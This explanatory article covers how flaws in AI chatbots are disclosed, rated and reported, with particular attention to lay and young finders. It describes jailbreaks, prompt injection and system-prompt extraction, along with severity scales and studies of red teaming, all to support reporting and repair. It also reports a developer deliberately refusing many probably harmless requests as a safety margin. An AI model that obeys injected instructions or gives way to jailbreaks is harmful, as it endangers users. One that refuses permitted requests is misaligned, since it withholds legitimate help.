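# Disclosing flaws in AI systems: norms, reporting routes and rules for non-expert and young finders

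## How the disclosure of flaws works

Flaw disclosure means telling the people who can fix a product, and eventually the public, that something is wrong with it. Security researchers and software companies developed most of its customs over about thirty years and are now adapting them to AI systems such as chatbots and image generators. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a reporting system of the same name, defines a *flaw* as any condition or behavior that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened.

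Suppose a student with a cold asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website whether she can take two remedies together. The chatbot says yes, but the leaflets in both boxes warn against it because the remedies contain the same painkiller. She asks again in the same words and gets the correct warning, but on the third try she gets the wrong answer again. She cannot program and has not broken into any system, but she has found a flaw that could hurt other people. She has to decide whether to tell the pharmacy, her followers, or the AI company that supplies the model, if she can find out which one it is.

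### The parties and what they want

The student is the *finder*. Most finders send in their own reports, but CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, treats the *reporter* as a separate role, and a parent or teacher can fill it for a child. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.) Some finders only want the flaw fixed, others want credit or money, and nearly all want to avoid getting in trouble for having looked. CERT/CC advises companies to presume that anyone who took the time to report a problem means well.

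The *developer* is whoever built the model; security writers usually say "vendor". Developers want to hear about flaws privately and have time to fix them, partly for engineering reasons and partly to protect their reputation. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, pointed out in the company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that even a 1% failure rate in testing an update could affect millions of customers. CERT/CC observes that vendors sometimes prefer that nobody ever hears of a vulnerability, because they want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press.

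The pharmacy is the *deployer*, the organization that offers a product built on someone else's model. With ordinary software, the deployer installs the developer's patch. A pharmacy cannot retrain a language model, but it can put a warning on the page or take the chatbot offline that afternoon, so it may protect its customers sooner than the developer can.

A *coordinator* is an independent body that passes a report to every affected party and helps them agree on publication. CERT/CC recommends one when the reporter lacks experience, when many vendors are involved or when the reporter and vendor have fallen out. BSA, a trade association of software companies, also counts recognized bug bounty providers as coordinators, although these providers' customers are the companies that receive the reports.

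The system's other users have the most at stake but usually take no part in the disclosure. They want to know about the flaw before it hurts them, and they need a warning that includes something they can do about it.

### Silence, publication or coordination

The simplest choice is to do nothing. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC calls this perfectly reasonable in many situations, such as when the finder is busy, the product is not hers, or it is near the end of its life. Some finders keep quiet on principle, hoping that nobody malicious will notice the flaw, and others because they have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal it. The risk is that someone else can find the same flaw. It is hard to know how often silence turns out well, because these cases stay hidden.

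Under *full disclosure*, by contrast, the finder publishes everything at once, often including a working demonstration of the attack. Its defenders argue that users have a right to the facts and can then protect themselves or buy something else, that other researchers can check the claim, and that public pressure makes companies act. Between publication and repair, however, attackers know about the vulnerability and users may have no remedy.

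*Coordinated disclosure* falls between the two. The finder reports the flaw privately, the developer gets a chance to investigate and fix it, and publication follows. CERT/CC divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. Throughout, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, until no action remains and no one else needs to be told. Disclosure can also be partial. A vendor may warn only its own customers, or a finder may publish enough for users to protect themselves but withhold the technical details.

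Some evidence supports both halves of the middle course, that a period of secrecy protects users and that the prospect of publication keeps the developer working. *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, by CERT/CC, which is itself a coordinator, cites earlier research at Carnegie Mellon which found that neither extreme is socially optimal. In Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), the manager Matt Thomlinson wrote that ten years of experience had shown that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public, but he gave no figures, and Microsoft had an interest in the answer. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and others as evidence that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up the release of patches.

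The argument for secrecy also depends on someone wanting to exploit the flaw. Publishing a way into a hospital's records helps people who want to break in, whereas publishing that a chatbot gives wrong advice about cold remedies mostly warns people with colds. In the chatbot case, the student's reasons for telling the developer first are fairness and the chance of a quicker repair.

### From the Morris worm to the ISO standards

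In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread through the early internet, and the people trying to stop it had no central point for sharing fixes. The Computer Emergency Response Team at the Software Engineering Institute was formed in response on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA (1988), the US defense research agency behind the team, announced it a month later as a service for research users of the internet and a prototype for similar teams elsewhere. Its coordination center, CERT/CC, has passed vulnerability reports between finders and vendors ever since.

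Written procedures came later. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process" in 2002, and the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council followed with a framework in 2004. There are now two international standards. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018 edition) covers disclosure, which means how a company receives outside reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019 edition) covers handling, the work inside the company between receiving a report and releasing a fix. Governments have since written the practice into law. The European Union's NIS 2 Directive, for example, gave member states until 17 October 2024 to adopt and publish a coordinated disclosure policy.

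### Policies, bounties, embargoes, CVE and CVSS

A *disclosure policy* is an organization's published rules for receiving reports. It states what is in scope, where to send a report, and what the finder may do. Many policies include some form of safe harbor, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith. Some companies publish only an email address. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the policies of 264 AI companies and found no reporting channel of any kind at 96 of them (36%).

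A *bug bounty* is a program that pays for valid reports. Piao and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend finding the same problems itself.

An *embargo* is a limited period in which the finder holds off publishing so that the developer can fix the flaw. Information can leak during an embargo, and CERT/CC warns that this risk grows the longer the embargo lasts and the more people know about the flaw. People in the field disagree most about how long an embargo should last. Evidence that attackers are already using the vulnerability is usually a reason to end it early.

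The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, manages a public catalog of vulnerabilities called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each vulnerability has an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. For instance, CVE-2023-29374 is a vulnerability in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue identifiers within their own areas, and MITRE handles disputes.

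The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (*CVSS*) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, where 9.0 and above counts as critical. An analyst answers a standard set of questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet, whether the attack needs a password, and how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A formula turns the answers into the score.

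### Why "coordinated" and not "responsible"

Reporting a flaw privately and then waiting before publishing it used to be called *responsible disclosure*, and many companies still use the term. Microsoft dropped it in July 2010. Shortly before, a Google researcher had published details of a Windows vulnerability after he and Microsoft failed to agree on a timetable for the fix, as SC Magazine reported in *Microsoft announces coordinated plan for bug reporting*.

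Moussouris objected that "responsible" means different things to different people. Most vendors took it to mean that the finder tells only the vendor until the vendor issues a patch, which lets the vendor set its own deadline. Dino Dai Zovi, a vulnerability researcher in New York, said in Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that the term implied that anything outside Microsoft's strict definition was irresponsible. Even Wysopal, who had helped to write the "responsible" process of 2002, now called the word too loaded, and the title of the draft ISO standard had already dropped it.

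In practice not much changed. Thomlinson conceded that the new approach was not a huge departure, and Microsoft still regarded publication outside its guidelines as an unnecessary risk to customers. The main addition was that once attacks are under way, finder and vendor may publish advice on protection before a patch exists. But the new word has an advantage, because it describes what people do without judging their character. A finder who publishes after months without a reply can show the emails she sent. If the word is "responsible", she first has to defend herself, which is harder for a student whose school may hear of the matter.

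### What is different about AI

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy. The definition of an AI flaw borrows most of that wording but adds safety and other unwanted effects. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a separate process for this wider class. Piao and colleagues describe one view that AI doesn't need a separate process because the mechanism hardly matters. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or on a language model. That seems right for leaks. It is less helpful for the cold remedies example, where nobody has attacked anything but the chatbot's advice is dangerous. CVSS has little to measure there either, and scoring the severity of a jailbreak, a technique that makes a model give responses its safeguards should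 block, requires different questions.

The student found her flaw using a leaflet and no code. Many AI flaws can be found without code, and many appear only when large numbers of people use a system. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre describes outsiders as well placed to find them. But people who find flaws this way have seldom heard of embargoes or coordinators. Longpre said that reports at the time tended either to get lost in a developer's inbox or to be posted on social media to shame the developer, and neither route ensured that anyone fixed the problem.

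Her second attempt, which produced a correct answer, shows another difficulty. Language models work with probabilities, so the same question can bring different replies. Suppose the bad answer appears once in 50 tries. An engineer who tests the report ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times) of seeing nothing wrong, and may well close the case. Yet if customers ask the chatbot the question ten thousand times a day, it gives the bad answer around 200 times. This is why Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the unwanted output appears. The date of the finder's test also matters, because developers run most consumer models on their own servers and can change them without showing users a version number. An engineer may fail to reproduce a real flaw because the model has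 changed since the finder saw it.

Repairs are also less clear-cut. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and show that the old attack no longer works. A developer who trains a model against one kind of bad answer, or adds a filter, may make that answer much rarer without being able to promise that it is gone. Some weaknesses come from the method itself. CERT/CC once issued a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, are vulnerable to inputs designed to make them assign the wrong label. It had no obvious party to notify, because the inventors of gradient descent could not repair the affected products and nobody had a list of the companies that made them. Under coordinated disclosure, the parties publish a flaw after it is fixed, but with flaws like these they can disagree about whether a fix has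 happened at all. Hosted chatbots are easier to update, because the developer improves the model on its own servers and users do not have to install anything.

A flaw in one company's model often turns up in another's, because developers use similar data and designs. Many products also run on the same few models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder is left to notify every affected company. If the student tells only the pharmacy and publishes once its chatbot has improved, she may reveal a flaw that a dozen other chatbots still have.

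Coordinators reduce the number of conversations companies need to have. Ten companies need 45 conversations if each talks to all the others, but only ten if they all talk through a coordinator. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a routing system in which companies and agencies subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models. FLARE-AI now provides part of this by letting anyone write one report and send it to several recipients, including CERT/CC. CERT/CC's analysts can look for the same weakness at other vendors and issue CVE identifiers, as Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

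## Which AI flaws should be reported, and how serious they are

The student with the cold could see that the chatbot's answer was wrong, but she may not have known that it counted as a flaw or whether it was worth reporting. Specialist terms help with this up to a point, although they overlap.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

Longpre and colleagues use *flaw* as the broadest term, covering problems with or without an attacker, whether or not they have hurt anyone yet. They define *hazard* and *vulnerability* in the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The terms differ mainly in which profession uses them. Safety engineers, who worry about accidents, would call a loose stair a hazard, while security professionals, who worry about attackers, would call a broken lock a vulnerability. With AI, one condition can easily be both. An assistant that deletes files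 without asking is a hazard when it misunderstands its owner, and a vulnerability if a stranger can trigger the deletion.

An incident is an event, so one flaw can cause many incidents and remain afterwards. Policy violations count as well as harm, so on a strict reading every forbidden answer is an incident, including the one the finder gets while checking. The FLARE-AI form is more practical. Reporters answer yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure, and to whether someone with bad intent could use it. A third question identifies sexual material involving children, which needs a separate reporting route. As far as the student knows, the first two answers are no for the cold remedies, so she has found a hazard. If a customer ended up in the hospital after following the chatbot's advice, the student would be reporting an incident.

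Breaking an implied policy also counts as a flaw, which is especially important for lay finders. A pharmacy is unlikely to publish a rule that its chatbot must not double a customer's painkiller dose, but people expect it not to. Longpre and colleagues concede that deciding what counts as a flaw involves disputable value judgments. They propose accepting every report and sorting them afterwards, which makes more work for the recipient but misses fewer real problems.

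### Kinds of AI flaw

In a *data leak*, a system discloses information to someone who has no right to see it. *Harmful output* is content that could hurt someone, and *biased output* treats one group of people worse than another. A *plain error* is a wrong answer. All four terms describe what the system produced.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are ways of making an AI system do something it shouldn't. In a jailbreak, the person typing gets around the developer's safeguards. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them against the user's interest, usually without the user's knowledge. A finding can therefore need two names, one for the method and one for the result. If hidden instructions make an assistant send out its user's address book, the finding is both a prompt injection and a data leak.

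Ordinary errors are the hardest flaws to set a reporting threshold for. Chatbots make so many that nobody could process a report for every wrong date. An error is worth reporting when someone might rely on it and get hurt, or when it keeps recurring in a product made specifically to get that thing right.

### Six findings

A chatbot may show a user what looks like another person's text. If the text came from someone else's conversation, this is a data leak and already an incident. The person who wrote it is at risk, and so is the finder, whose own conversations may be shown to strangers. But language models can also invent a convincing name, address and complaint to a landlord, or repeat a public web page from their training data, and the finder cannot easily tell which has happened. Looking the person up or prompting for more would make a real leak worse. The finder should report the text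 the same day and let the company check its records.

A wrong medicine dose from an AI system is a plain error that endangers anyone who takes it, especially small children, whose parents may not know what a normal amount looks like. Its urgency depends on the size of the error and whether the reader would catch it. Advice to take forty tablets would make most adults stop and check, but twice the right amount of syrup might not. The finder should tell the deployer the same day. If someone has already taken the medicine, contacting a doctor or poison center comes first.

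When an assistant follows instructions hidden in a web page, the finder has seen prompt injection, which is a vulnerability. The possible harm to the user depends on what the assistant can do. One that only summarizes pages may give her a false summary, while one with access to her email could forward her messages to a stranger. Developers know about this kind of attack and have not eliminated it. The startup Gray Swan publishes test results for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% of the time against the least resistant, an open model from Nvidia. A developer therefore learns little from a report that injection is possible. A report with the address of a live page containing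 such instructions is much more useful and is urgent, because someone may have put them there to attack visitors.

A chatbot that answers a dangerous question it first refused may have a faulty safeguard, in which case the user has found a jailbreak, perhaps without meaning to. The refusal may also have been the mistake. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement about one of its Claude models, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The people at risk are those an attacker could hurt with the answer. The urgency depends on how much the answer adds to what anyone could find in a library, which a lay finder often cannot judge. She should not ask more dangerous questions to find out, because a private report with what she already has is enough.

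If a chatbot gives worse help to people who write in one dialect, its output is biased. The harm requires no attacker and has probably already begun, and the risk is greater if the system marks essays or sorts job applications. A single poor answer may be due to chance, but the finder can ask 20 questions in both the dialect and the standard language, then have a friend choose the better answer to each without knowing which is which. If there were no real difference between the answers, there would be about a 2% chance of the friend preferring the standard version's answer at least 15 times. A day's delay matters less here than with the medicine, but the flaw can still be serious because small losses to each speaker may add up to a large loss for the group. Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that severity ratings must distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society.

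Finally, a pupil gets a homework tool to reveal its hidden instructions, or *system prompt*, the text that a company places ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. This usually puts nobody in danger, even though it feels like hacking. Anthropic does not regard techniques that reveal Claude's system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, does not try to prevent them, and publishes the prompts itself. The maker of the homework tool may feel differently about its own text, so a polite note is reasonable but not urgent. The exception is a prompt that contains something secret, such as a password, a pupil's details or the answers to next week's test, because the pupil has then found a data leak.

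### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary more in seriousness than any of the other findings, and companies have put the most effort into grading them. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A *minor* jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests within that margin. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak produces one specific harmful behavior, and Anthropic typically considers it of low to moderate severity because its narrowness limits the attacker. A *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and that those reported so far were minor. Anthropic had an interest in that assessment because it had just had to suspend the model over one of the reported jailbreaks.

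Other organizations use a numerical threshold. The research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological or cyber threats, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Its researchers ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them and none in the other two. On a set of 40 requests, a jailbreak would have to work at least 31 times to qualify. Pupils should not be asking a chatbot 40 questions about weapons, so a lay finder cannot establish that a jailbreak is universal and does not need to try.

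A narrow jailbreak is less worrying than a broad one, but an attacker with one goal may need only one answer. A jailbreak is worth reporting even if the finder doesn't know which type it is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But fixes can make a product less useful. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique reported for Fable 5 in over 99% of cases, and the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. Companies need some way to rank jailbreaks by seriousness, because treating every minor one as an emergency would make their products steadily worse for everyone else.

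### Flaws that carry over to other models

Longpre and colleagues use "universal" differently, to describe flaws that affect many AI systems. A jailbreak might get one chatbot to discuss every dangerous subject, or get ten companies' chatbots to discuss only one. *Transferable* is a clearer word for a flaw that affects different companies' models.

CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that jailbreaks researchers found on small open-weight models, which anyone can download, also worked directly on the leading systems. An attacker can therefore practice on a model that no company monitors. If a flaw looks harmless, its finder can easily check whether other systems share it. The student can ask two other chatbots about her cold remedies and include the results in her report. If the question is dangerous, she should leave this testing to whoever receives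 the report.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI, includes transfer in its severity score. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score out of 10 depends on the share of tested companies affected (weight 0.25), the share of models affected (0.15), the share of subjects to which the technique can be adapted (0.3), and the fidelity of the output (0.3). In 0DIN's own example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity. Multiplying each share by its weight and then by ten gives the points for each part, in the same order:

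1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95

If the same technique worked on only two models from one company, the score would fall to 5.2. Transfer can contribute at most 4 of the 10 points.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and assessors score them on four criteria.

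| Criterion | What assessors measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can already do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
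| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the jailbreak into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

The scores add up to a level, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the level given by the sum but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is severe enough to need a response by itself, because the weakness will take a long time to fix, or because the finding combines with other open findings.

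Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of slipping commands into a database, gets CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging component that much other software uses. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate that jailbreak as severe. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same vulnerability, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the ratings differ because only the attacker in 2021 would have gained a new way to attack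 systems.

A rating needs a date because publication can raise or lower it. A jailbreak technique gets the full score for discoverability once it is public, and a finder who keeps it confidential helps to hold that score down. But the score for capability gain falls once the *information* the jailbreak produces is public and defenders have built it into their tools, which can reduce the whole rating to zero.

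The way other companies' chatbots respond can also raise one score and lower another. If they give the same answer without a jailbreak, the jailbreak's capability gain under CJS is low. If they refuse at first but the same technique defeats them too, the 0DIN score goes up. CJS has no criterion for the number of companies affected. A finder who writes only that "it works on other chatbots as well" leaves out whether those chatbots refused first, which is needed to tell the two cases apart.

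In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, a successor to Anthropic's draft scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that it closely resembles the draft. Its four criteria are nearly the same, each is scored from 0 to 3, and the capability gain score sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. It also stressed that a jailbreak scored zero is not necessarily harmless, and that companies should handle it under their ordinary policies and security ratings.

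### Questions a non-expert can answer

The student could use only part of such a scale. To score capability gain, she would have to know what attackers' tools can already do and how many of the model's suggestions would fail in practice. Scoring breadth would require her to try more attacks, which is a bad idea. She can help with ease and discoverability because she knows things the company doesn't, such as how many attempts she made and whether she saw the technique in a video. If someone without training found a jailbreak by accident, that suggests others will too. But a zero for capability gain, which she can't judge, overrides the scores for ease and discoverability.

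Most of what she is likely to find also falls outside the scale. Only one of the six findings above, the dangerous question, could receive a CJS level, and only if it concerned cyberattacks. The wrong dose has no level, although it could put a child in the hospital. That is reasonable for a tool for security teams, but it makes CJS a poor guide for deciding whether to report.

The yes-or-no questions in FLARE-AI are much easier. They sort reports by type, however, and do not tell the recipient which to open first. A few more questions in plain language would help with that:

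- Who could get hurt, and could they recover?
- Would they notice the mistake in time?
- Could it happen again today?
- How did you come across it, and how many tries did it take?

The wrong syrup dose could hurt a child, who might not recover and would not notice the mistake, and it could happen again within the hour. A parent who has seen it should phone the pharmacy. The flaw involving the homework tool's instructions normally hurts nobody, so an email next week is enough.

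A form for lay finders also needs an "I don't know" option. When Longpre and colleagues had security researchers file reports using an early version of FLARE-AI, the participants pointed out that some questions had no "unknown" option, and a fourteen-year-old is even more likely to need one.

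## What non-expert finders contribute, and where their reports fail

A fourteen-year-old who ticks "I don't know" on a form may still have noticed something that nobody at the company has. This is easy to miss because "non-expert" can refer to someone who lacks any of three kinds of knowledge. Someone without *security training* may not know how an attacker would use a flaw, what to call it or whom to tell. Someone without *machine-learning training* may not realize that a model can invent a convincing medical record. Someone without *knowledge of the subject* can't tell that a model's answer is wrong.

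Few people lack all three kinds of knowledge. A pharmacist who has never written code would spot the mistake about the cold remedies at once, while a professional hacker might miss it. A company's engineers can supply the security and machine-learning knowledge that a report lacks, but they are less likely to know a particular dialect or religion, and may not notice what they are missing.

The evidence in a report also depends on whether the finder came across the flaw by accident or went looking for it. An accidental discovery shows that the flaw occurs in ordinary use, but the finder may have only one screenshot. Someone who tests on purpose can repeat the question, change one word at a time and count the results, but she may also find problems that ordinary users would never meet. Many finders do both, like the student, who found the wrong answer by accident and began testing when she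 asked again.

### What everyday users noticed

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which people noticed harmful or biased behavior in a system they were using and investigated it. They studied four of these closely, using discussion threads, news reports and academic papers.

Two of the four cases concerned Twitter, which automatically cropped photos to the part it predicted people would look at. A researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter cropped the colleague out. Other users tried their own photos, built on each other's results and posted counter-evidence when they found it. A few Twitter employees offered suggestions, which the users' tests contradicted. Twitter said it had tested the service for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues think those tests missed the problem because people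 used the cropping tool in ways the team had not anticipated.

In other cases the finder needed to know a language or a culture. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the phrase was addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester who read only the English would have seen a polite sentence. Shen and colleagues also recount an earlier study of a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that captions images. After the release, the team learned that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches", a kind of bias it had not considered.

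These cases can't show how often lay users succeed. Shen and colleagues started from well-known examples and then searched news and social media for more, so they were likely to miss users whose complaints went unnoticed. Many of the finders also had technical training. In nine of the 15 cases, the person who started the investigation was a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur. One of them, Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, was searching on Google when she saw an advertisement linking her own name to an arrest record. Her training helped her run a formal study afterwards, but she found the problem because the name was hers. The cases are better evidence for the value of being affected by a system than for the value of having no training.

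*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) points to behavioral studies of how users, alone and in groups, catch problems that expert audits miss. Working out what causes these problems is harder. Small business owners on the review site Yelp noticed that their good reviews were not showing prominently and suspected Yelp of favoring advertisers. They compared notes on Yelp's forums, and lawsuits followed. But an owner can't tell from a hidden review whether Yelp is punishing her or a filter has mistaken the review for a fake. On Booking.com, users noticed that hotel ratings did not match the scores they expected, and a researcher who had run into the same problem later did a formal audit to get firmer evidence. A company that receives a lay report should check the observation even when the finder's explanation is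 wrong.

### People who go looking

Other users set out to make a chatbot misbehave, which people in the field call *red teaming*. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, an artist, a game designer, a student and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two gave high school as their highest level of education.

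Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed tried to jailbreak models out of curiosity and for fun, and partly because they worried about the harm the models could do. The researchers call the activity non-malicious and heavily dependent on teamwork. That may be true of the people they met, but people with malicious aims, such as fraud, are unlikely to agree to a recorded video interview. The findings help explain why so many early jailbreaks appeared on Twitter and Reddit, because people who enjoy showing friends what they found would get less out of emailing a company privately.

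Inie and colleagues also summarize a study by Yu and others, who asked 92 people from different backgrounds to try jailbreaking language models. People with no computing background or special knowledge of these models succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. Both studies are a poor guide to how often an untrained person would succeed now, because developers have since worked much harder on their safeguards. FAR.AI, for example, found no universal jailbreak in two of the leading models it attacked.

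Public competitions can recruit many more testers. HackAPrompt, a global contest, produced a large collection of jailbreaks, but nearly every entrant was trying to make the model print the same boastful sentence. Inie and colleagues wonder whether this goal influenced the strategies people chose, and it certainly limited what they could discover. Such a contest measures how well a safeguard withstands many attackers, but it gives a Persian speaker no reason to mention the condolences.

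### A stranger's medical record

Adam Uzonyi, who founded and runs a programming school, was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him what looked like someone else's medical information. He reported this to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties. The report eventually received Bugcrowd's top priority rating, P1 or "critical", and OpenAI paid him $2,000 and marked the problem as fixed. The fullest account is his own paper, *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026), which reconstructs the events from the platform's activity log.

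Uzonyi can program and calls himself an independent security researcher, so his case illustrates accidental discovery more than missing training. Even so, his report nearly failed. A reviewer closed it as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact, and the platform marked a follow-up as a duplicate. Uzonyi then sent another report, whose title began with "URGENT", in which he blamed prompt injection, although nobody had hidden any instructions. He now considers that the wrong term. The first report was eventually reopened, with a message that a broader internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which occurred "only in narrow conditions".

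Uzonyi contradicts himself on whether OpenAI confirmed that the text came from another user, rather than being *hallucinated* (made up) by the model. In his abstract, he writes that it did. Later, he writes that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the text contained personal or health information. The later statement fits OpenAI's message, which mentions only output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information", so the abstract overstates the evidence.

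The rating, the payment and the repair are good evidence that something was broken, since a company has little reason to pay for an ordinary hallucination, but they don't establish whose text it was. Uzonyi's theories are that ChatGPT may have confused two users' sessions in a cache (a store of earlier work that saves computing time), or that a search of uploaded files may have included another customer's files. He did not test either theory, and OpenAI has not published the cause.

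Uzonyi also argues that a model would rarely make up a record with consistent dates, diagnostic codes and file details. That seems weak as proof, because models are good at consistent detail, but it is a good reason to investigate. Only OpenAI can search its logs and stored files for the same text. If the text was already in another customer's account when Uzonyi received it, and nowhere public, the leak was almost certainly real.

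Sending the same prompt again can't replace a check of the logs. If the fault occurs only when two customers' requests collide in some rare way, a reviewer could try all afternoon and see nothing. Uzonyi therefore recommends that every report of another person's data go to someone with access to the logs before anyone closes it. Staff would spend some time on patients the AI invented, but this is the only way to find the reports that involve real patients.

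### Why recipients close the door

Reviewers have reason to be impatient, because many of the reports they read are worthless. The best figures on this come from open-source projects, whose maintainers often discuss their problems in public. These maintainers receive reports about ordinary software, so their experience applies only partly to chatbots.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, takes reports through HackerOne, another bounty platform. Between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, its team received more than 30 reports, all of them invalid according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that the team responded by requiring a score of at least 1.0 on *Signal*, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. At first, newcomers could still send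 a limited number of reports. On 19 February, Node.js stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from newcomers without a score and told them to contact the security team on Slack.

Thirty reports was a lot for a project that had received 352 over about two years, or roughly 15 a month. Volunteers do much of the work of reading each report, trying to reproduce the problem and explaining the verdict. The threshold did not bring the total down. The OpenJS Foundation writes in its update for the second quarter of 2026 that reports jumped to 4.6 times their earlier level in February, after AI scanning tools arrived, and that the team received 65 in March. There might have been even more without the threshold, but the figures suggest that many of the reports came from people who already had a score or who got around the rule.

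The curl project, whose program for transferring data runs on billions of devices, began paying for reports in April 2019 and went on to confirm 87 vulnerabilities and pay out more than $100,000. It later received what its founder, Daniel Stenberg, calls "AI slop", long and confident reports of problems that don't exist. In May 2025 he announced that curl would ban anyone who sent one, and said he had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help (Willison, 2025). By January 2026 he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, and curl would have lost these if it had rejected everything written with AI.

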